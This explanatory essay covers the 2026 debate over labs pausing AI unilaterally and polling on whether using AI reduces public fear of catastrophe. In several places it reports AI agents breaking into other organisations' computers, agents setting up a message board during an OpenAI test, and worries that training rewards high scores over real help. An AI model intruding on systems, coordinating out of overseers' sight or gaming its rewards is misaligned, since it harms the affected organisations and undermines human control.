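The fiercest argument over this question in the autumn of 2026 was among people who all take the danger seriously. Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in his essay "Against SURA". The passage quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes three demands: companies that worry about alignment should stop, whatever their rivals do; employees who worry about it should resign, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than the rest; and countries that worry about it should ban or heavily restrict AI progress,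 even if China continues.

Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. His fallback is Plan C, in which the most careful companies build powerful AI well before anyone else and use their lead to make it safe. They would release it only at "the last possible moment", just before careless competitors caught up. He argues that nobody will be left to carry out Plan C if the careful companies have all stopped and their best safety researchers have resigned.

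Mowshowitz agrees that much of the hope may lie in some version of Plan C, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks that people who resign and explain why help make a global pause possible, and that reasonable forms of SURA probably improve the odds of Plan C too. News that a worried researcher had resigned from Anthropic broke a few days before Amodei's September essay. There is no evidence that the resignation changed Amodei's mind, and he gave other reasons.

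Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he compares it to the openly nationalist view that America should build powerful AI first and dominate. He argues that Alexander's version sounds wiser and kinder, but that in practice both encourage the people who consider themselves the good guys to race ahead. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says he would much prefer a pause by everyone or, failing that, a pause that the careful companies arrange among themselves, so the two are arguing about what to do if neither pause happens.

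Buterin is right that the two plans look the same until the last few months. Plan C differs only if the leader uses its lead to pause, and an outsider can't tell beforehand whether it will. The lead may also be too short. A careful American company has to worry about other American companies, which can be closer behind it than China is, and a lead of weeks would leave little time to pause. Irving's conditional pause seems better than either extreme, because a company can try it now and return to the race if it fails.

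### People who distrust the companies, and accelerationists who want a slower pace

Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make companies careless, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. The company was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors that it could one day compete for a market worth $30 trillion. Even if Amodei is sincere, a slower pace would suit Anthropic because it is ahead.

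Evaluators inside the companies are only a partial answer, because a company that invites them in can also ask them to leave. A law could give them the right to stay, publish their findings and report to officials who can act. Amodei's November outline moves in that direction, unlike the accord, which makes it harder to accuse him of wanting only self-regulation. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the companies signed the accord that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to break into other systems. An outside auditor might have heard those warnings, but the accord gave nobody outside the company the power to make the executives act on them.

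Another difficulty, according to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), is that governments can't keep up with AI either. Amodei made the same complaint in June, comparing politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Rules that Congress wrote for the models of 2026 could be out of date before companies had to follow them. That is a reason for lawmakers to let an agency revise the details, and to slow the technology a little.

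Some accelerationists accept a slower frontier because they want AI to spread. Venkatesh Rao's motto about slow and smooth AI expresses this idea. Alexander's practical argument is that governments overreact to disasters, as they did with air travel after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI that crashed a few websites or helped terrorists make a handful of people ill might lead to rules far harsher than anything Congress is discussing now. If a 1 percent increase in training costs halved the chance of such an accident, even someone who cared only about speed should gladly accept it.

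## Does wider use of AI reduce fear of catastrophe?

Frightened voters are more likely to want harsh rules, so accelerationists have a practical interest in how long the fear of AI lasts. Many of them expect it to fade as people use the technology and benefit from it. But Americans use AI much more than they did in 2023 and are still about as worried, or more so. Fear of extinction fell in 2024 but rose again while use was still growing.

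### Why fear might fade, or grow

Marc Andreessen made a version of the prediction that fear of AI will fade with wider use in June 2023, when he called the fear a moral panic and wrote that every important new technology, from electric light to the internet, had set one off. A month earlier, Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, had compared the alarm about generative AI to earlier "tech panics", which grow while a technology is new and die down as people come to understand it. Such predictions rarely include a date, so they are hard to prove wrong.

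Wider use of AI could plausibly reduce fear of catastrophe. People who see chatbots make simple mistakes, such as getting a train timetable wrong, may find it hard to imagine AI taking over the world. People also tend to forgive a technology that helps them, and those whose pension or salary depends on AI have a reason to think well of it. Each year without a disaster also makes the old warnings seem more like false alarms. But the signatories of the 2023 pause letter were worried about systems more powerful than GPT-4, so years of harmless use of GPT-4 are weak evidence that those systems would be safe.

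Wider use can also make people more afraid, because some lose work to AI and others read about AI agents breaking into companies. People may also come to respect what the systems can do. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people at driving a car has fallen by seven percentage points since 2023, and the share who think it gives worse medical advice has fallen by five.

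Evidence from earlier technologies is inconclusive. In a YouGov (2026) survey of Americans, 77 percent said computers had been good for society and 65 percent said the same of the internet. But only 26 percent said so of social media, and 53 percent said it had done harm, after about fifteen years of use by most American adults. Opinion of AI was closer to that of social media, with 29 percent positive and 43 percent negative.

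### What happened to opinion between 2021 and 2026

Testing the prediction requires polls that repeat the same question for several years, and Our World in Data notes that such polls on AI are rare. Three series are long enough to be useful. The longest, reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. Only YouGov's series covers extinction. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI would end the human race.

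| Question | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about extinction | – | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% (December) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |

In Pew's series, nearly all the increase in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months people could try ChatGPT. Concern has hardly moved since, although the share of adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). If use calmed people much, concern should have started to fall by now. Perhaps it would have risen without the extra use, but Pew's figures can't show that.

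Concern rose among younger adults and fell among older ones, which the average doesn't show. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 47 percent. The decline in the older group fits the prediction, but that group doesn't use AI especially heavily.

Fear of extinction faded for a while, then rose again. YouGov's April 2023 poll came less than two weeks after the pause letter, when the subject was widely covered in the news. The share of respondents who were concerned fell to 43 percent by November (YouGov, 2023) and to 36 percent by the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. It then rose from 37 to 43 percent between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). Gallup found a similar pattern, with attitudes improving for two years and then getting worse.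 Over the same period, the share of people who told Gallup they knew something about AI rose from 64 to 70 percent.

### The autumn of 2026

By September 2026, liberals were more likely than conservatives to fear that AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023. Among conservatives, the figure was 44 percent, almost unchanged from 45 percent.

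Differences in use can't explain that split, because Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally. In the summer of 2026, 33 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans had used it many times or almost every day in the past month, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Party loyalty is a more likely explanation. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reported that Trump had refused a slowdown that summer and denounced a "sick conspiracy" against AI. As recently as October 2025, the research group Clearer Thinking had found that political views had no significant effect on overall concern about AI.

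Other polls that month gave higher figures. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38 percent who were very concerned. The 30-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73 percent and YouGov's 43 percent does not measure a rise in fear, because far more people will agree that something could potentially be a threat than that it might actually end the human race.

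These polls also came within weeks of widely publicized warnings and several AI company heads' call for a slower pace. Concern faded after a similar burst of news in 2023, and some of the 2026 concern may fade too, whether or not people use AI more.

### Extinction, jobs and electricity bills

Most polls about "concern" over AI don't separate fear of human extinction from more ordinary worries, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the spring of 2025, concern about extinction rose while the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell, according to YouGov.

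Since then, fear for jobs has grown. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 30 percent of employed adults worried in March 2026 that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 24 percent in May 2023. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71 percent of respondents expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

Young people's views on AI and jobs changed most. In May 2026 CBS News (2026) found that younger Americans were less likely than older ones to expect job losses, and suggested that greater familiarity with AI might be the reason. A month later, Pew found that 73 percent of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, level with people aged 30 to 64. That share had risen from 61 percent in two years, although young people had presumably not become less familiar with AI.

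Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area grew from 49 to 61 percent between late winter and summer 2026, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country stayed at about 40 percent. Some of the local opposition may come from concern about electricity bills rather than fear of superintelligence.

People who fear extinction from AI often give it low priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calculates that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI in their top two. That is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Some may not have fully believed their answer, and others may think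 they can do nothing about the risk. Either way, the debate could fade while a large minority still thought extinction likely.

Most Americans say the danger of losing control of AI is important when pollsters ask about it directly. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous agents.

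Many of them also want AI's benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, and that they are hopeful about science. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

### Are users less afraid?

Regular users of AI have a better opinion of it than non-users, but only in some respects. Annenberg surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026 and grouped them by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it "a few times" at most, and heavy users "many times" or almost every day. The table shows the share of each group that expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

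| Effect on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Household utility costs (February–March) | 34% | 39% | 38% |

The gap for the country as a whole is large, and too big to be due to chance. But heavy users are as pessimistic as non-users about jobs and privacy. They seem to hope for more from AI without fearing these harms any less. In the earlier survey, 72 percent of heavy users expected AI to be good for medical research, compared with 31 percent of non-users.

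Annenberg didn't ask about extinction, and the little evidence available is more about knowledge of AI than use of it. In YouGov's poll at the end of 2024, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, 13 points above the average. People who use AI more also tend to know more about it. In Annenberg's survey, 91 percent of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53 percent of non-users. But some people may have read a lot about AI because it already frightened them.

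### Does using AI change people's minds?

Even where users worry less about AI than non-users do, using it may not be the reason, because people who already distrust AI avoid it and people who like it use it more. If four of ten users dislike AI and two of those four stop using it, the share of users who dislike it falls from 40 to 25 percent (two of eight), although nobody has changed their mind.

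Some disappointed users may have given up AI in 2026. Annenberg surveyed mostly the same people in February and March and again in the summer. Between the two surveys, the share who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent. The share who were pessimistic about AI's effect on the country rose from 46 to 54 percent among non-users and fell from 34 to 29 percent among heavy users, as would be expected if disappointed users were quitting. But the groups are small, and changes of this size could be due to chance.

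Adults under 30 are much more likely to use AI than people over 65, but they are also more pessimistic about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47 percent of the younger group expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30 percent of the older group. The age group that uses AI more is therefore more worried, even though individuals who use it more tend to worry less. Neither pattern shows how starting to use AI would change a particular person's view.

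A panel study, which interviews the same people more than once, can give better evidence. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice. The share who expected AI to harm the country fell by 1.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3, so there was no clear change. The same people's opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points, so the panel was large enough to detect a big shift. But Annenberg doesn't report whether the people who began to use AI more became less worried, and the interviews were only four months apart. A stronger test would give a random group of non-users free access and some training, then compare their fears with those of a similar group a year later.

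### The United States and other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI, although their country builds the best models. In 2025 Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether AI made them more concerned or more excited. About half in the United States and Italy were more concerned, compared with 16 percent in South Korea, which also has a large AI industry.

In 2025 a smaller share of people used AI in China than in the US, but a far larger share trusted it, so use doesn't explain that difference either. People's experience of earlier technology, their trust in government and what they feel free to tell a pollster could all matter more.

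British opinion looks more like American opinion. In 2016 only 5 percent of Britons chose robots or AI when asked for up to three likely causes of human extinction. The title of YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) suggests that the figure jumped in 2023, after six years in which ordinary use of software grew without a similar rise. By October 2026 half of Britons used AI every week and many were still concerned about it, especially about privacy and trust, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

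### What warnings do to readers

If news drives fear more than use does, reading a warning should change people's opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), with 97 Americans recruited online between January and May 2026. The participants answered questions about AI, read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, and then answered again. One excerpt compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons.

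Afterwards, readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make it safe. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. For safety testing, the factor was about 37. These factors measure how strong the evidence is that opinions changed, but not how much they changed.

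The results were inconclusive on whether the articles made readers more likely to think that humans could lose control of AI, which was the question closest to catastrophe. Readers didn't become more likely to think that AI would replace human workers. The articles made people think worse of AI in general, but didn't clearly make them more afraid of what the articles were about.

The experiment had weaknesses too. This part had no comparison group, so some readers may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The questions about control and about safety testing differed before and after, which could have shifted the averages. Everyone answered within about an hour, so the experiment couldn't show whether the effect lasted. The fall in concern during 2023 and 2024 suggests that it often doesn't last.

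### The people who use AI most

Many of the gravest warnings about AI come from staff at AI companies, who should be the least worried if familiarity and profit calm people. They use the technology all day, and many own shares in the companies. Some are calm, but more than a thousand signed the July 2026 letter asking for the means to control the pace of AI.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent in his 2023 post "My views on 'doom'". He has long worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people. He is also a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, so unfamiliarity with the technology is unlikely to explain his fear. Hinton has said publicly since 2023 that superintelligence is closer than he used to think and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

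Insiders' fears don't prove that using AI makes people afraid. People who already thought AI could be dangerous founded Anthropic, and many joined it for that reason, just as people who like AI are more likely to become heavy users. Other insiders, such as Jensen Huang and Yann LeCun, know the technology equally well and are far less alarmed.

Daily contact with AI may still affect how people see its future, even if it hardly changes their view of what AI can do now. Staff at AI companies can try unreleased models and see each one improve on the last, while most people know only today's chatbots, so staff might expect much more from AI in the next few years than the public does.

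A person can expect very capable AI without expecting a disaster. Experts are often more hopeful than the public. The Next Web (2026) reports that 73 percent of AI experts in Pew's research expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. Still, people who think AI will be hard to control will be more afraid the sooner they expect it to become very capable. If the insiders who expect rapid progress are right, the public may come to expect it too, and may become more afraid.

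Critics suspect that companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked prospectus, which set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of whether the company believes it, because lawyers put every conceivable risk in a prospectus. Jacob Coxon's decision to give up a well-paid research job to warn people is more convincing evidence of sincere belief, though it doesn't show that he is right.

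### Trying to change the mood

The Trump administration has tried to make Americans more optimistic about AI without waiting for them to get used to it. Basu summed up the terms of September's White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg said the companies had drawn up the accord to assure the public that their technology was trustworthy, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). On the same day, Trump launched America.gov, which uses AI to guide people to federal services. The website is closer to the idea of winning people over by having them use AI.

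Trump also signed the order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "AI" in official correspondence, reports and websites, and he asked Congress to put the new name into law. The order describes "a new era of Super Intelligence". He had earlier complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound "fake".

The new name could easily increase fear instead. For years people have heard the word "superintelligence" mostly in warnings, so voters may worry when they learn that the tax office has installed Super Intelligence. The name also blurs the useful distinction between superintelligence and existing AI, since a law against building superintelligence would appear to ban the government's own chatbots. If pollsters adopt the term, they will break the continuity of the few series of questions that make it possible to track public opinion.

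The new name, "Super Intelligence", may make no difference. In the main part of Hou and colleagues' study, 718 people read articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, in versions that did or didn't describe the software as if it were human. The wording had little or no effect on their opinions. Renaming the technology is a different kind of change, but the result suggests that readers respond more to what an article tells them than to its vocabulary. TechSpot wrote that the public was extremely unlikely to adopt the new name.

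Whether people are reassured about AI also depends on how much they trust those reassuring them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, only 24 percent of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, published nine days after the order, 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and 64 percent thought it was developing too fast.

People who want more regulation also try to change the public mood. Hyams, who sits on the board of a super PAC that supports AI guardrails, argues that accelerationists began emphasizing the threat from China because growing public concern had made "delay is murder" politically unpopular. The timing doesn't fit well, because Andreessen was already writing about beating China in June 2023. But it would make sense for politicians to prefer an argument about China if voters no longer believed promises of AI's benefits.

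### When calm is dangerous

Less fear can reflect a smaller danger, but it can also make the danger worse. Trust made the Patriot crews in Iraq slow to overrule their system. Familiarity may have had a similar effect at OpenAI, whose staff let the test continue after finding the agents' message board. Someone unfamiliar with the technology might have been more alarmed, and that alarm would have been justified.

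Fear can also lead to precautions that later give people good reason to be less afraid. People worry less about flying than they otherwise would because engineers and regulators spent decades studying crashes and fixing their causes. Fear of AI could fall for the same reason if developers learned to prevent the failures that frighten people now.

The fall in fear during 2024 doesn't seem to reflect a fall in danger. Nobody solved alignment that year, and the models became more capable. The pause letter and the extinction statement had dropped out of the news, and most people were thinking about other things. The rise in 2026 had more to do with events, because AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, though warnings from famous people probably added to it. If polls find Americans calmer in 2027, researchers will need to check whether the break-ins have stopped or newspapers are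 just no longer covering them.
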